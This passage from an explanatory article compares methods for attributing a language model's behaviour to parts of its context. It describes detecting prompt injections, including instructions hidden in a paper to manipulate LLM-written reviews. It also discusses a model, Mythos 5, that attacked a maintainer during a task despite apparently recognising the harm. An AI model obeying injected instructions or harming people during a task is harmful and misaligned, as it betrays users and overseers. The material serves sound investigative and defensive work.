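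Anthropic nevertheless says it trusts a model's reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than resampling or tools that read hidden states. Its reason is that researchers have the most experience interpreting the reasoning and answers. Experience alone seems a weak reason, given the company's retraction. Even so, a model's reasoning is often the best source of hypotheses. AISI's experiment began with the word "personas", and without it the investigators might not have known which facts to edit.

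### Finding injected instructions

Attribution is most useful when an attacker has hidden an instruction somewhere in a long context, such as a web page that an agent reads. The investigator then has a clear goal, which is to find the passage that caused the behavior. The attacker has usually also written that passage to have a strong effect by itself, which is why ContextCite found injected text so reliably.

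TracLLM makes the search practical for long contexts. It divides the context into groups of passages, scores each group's contribution to the response, keeps the highest-scoring groups, and divides those again until only a few passages remain. However, one search can take hundreds of seconds. AttnTrace, a 2025 method by Yanting Wang and colleagues, uses the model's attention weights instead. It averages the weights over only the most attended tokens in each passage, so that a long passage with one crucial phrase doesn't get a low score. It also repeats the calculation on random parts of the context, because attention may otherwise be split among several passages that could each produce the response. The AttnTrace paper reports that the method is faster and more accurate than TracLLM, and that it found instructions hidden in a research paper to manipulate reviews written by a language model.

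AttnTrace only has to find the right passage, not divide credit accurately among words, which may explain why it succeeds despite the poor results of raw attention elsewhere. An investigator can also easily check the result by deleting the passage and running the model again. If the behaviour disappears, the passage was necessary in that context. If it remains, there may be a second copy, or the passage may have attracted attention without causing the response.

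In the Mythos 5 case, attribution could not have found a hidden instruction to attack the maintainer, because there was none. The model's behaviour depended on the task, its own earlier work and the lack of an effective restriction. A search for the most influential passage might well have returned the description of the exercise, which would have been correct but of little use.

### Choosing a method and interpreting its score

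The right method depends on the question:

| Question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which passage triggered this response? | Score the passages with ContextCite, TracLLM or AttnTrace, then delete the top ones and rerun | Duplicate passages can hide one another |
| Which feature of a prompt causes a recurring error? | Try several plausible edits and resample, as CHIVE does | The edits may miss the real cause |
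| Would the model have acted differently if it had known a certain fact? | Add the fact, resume the task many times, and observe the actions | The edit may reveal a test |
| Does the model recognise a harm but act anyway? | Apply the same edits to its actions and to its answers | The question may prompt the recognition |
| Did an instruction work through the model's own plan? | Change the instruction and regenerate everything after it | Small effects require many runs |
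| Where did the information travel inside the model? | Patch hidden states | The result is not a score for a word |

A score of zero shows only that changing this text in this way, with the rest of the context in place, made no measurable difference to this output. The text may still have mattered if the prompt repeats it, if the model already knows what it says, if the text has already shaped a plan that remains in the transcript, or, with conditional replacement, if the context makes it predictable. The 16 edits had no effect on Mythos 5's attack, but that doesn't mean the model overlooked them, because its answers changed. We can still conclude that supplying those facts in a summary would not have been an adequate safeguard.

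A high score means that, in this context and with the replacement used, the output depended on the text. If the method never changes the input, even this needs to be confirmed by rerunning the model with the text changed. The score does not show what the model was trying to do or that the text is at fault. The name "max" is misleading, but the code is clear, and Gemma erred by relying on the names instead of the arithmetic. Renaming the parameters fixes the answer to that prompt, but the same function with parameters called "upper" and "lower" would still mislead the model.
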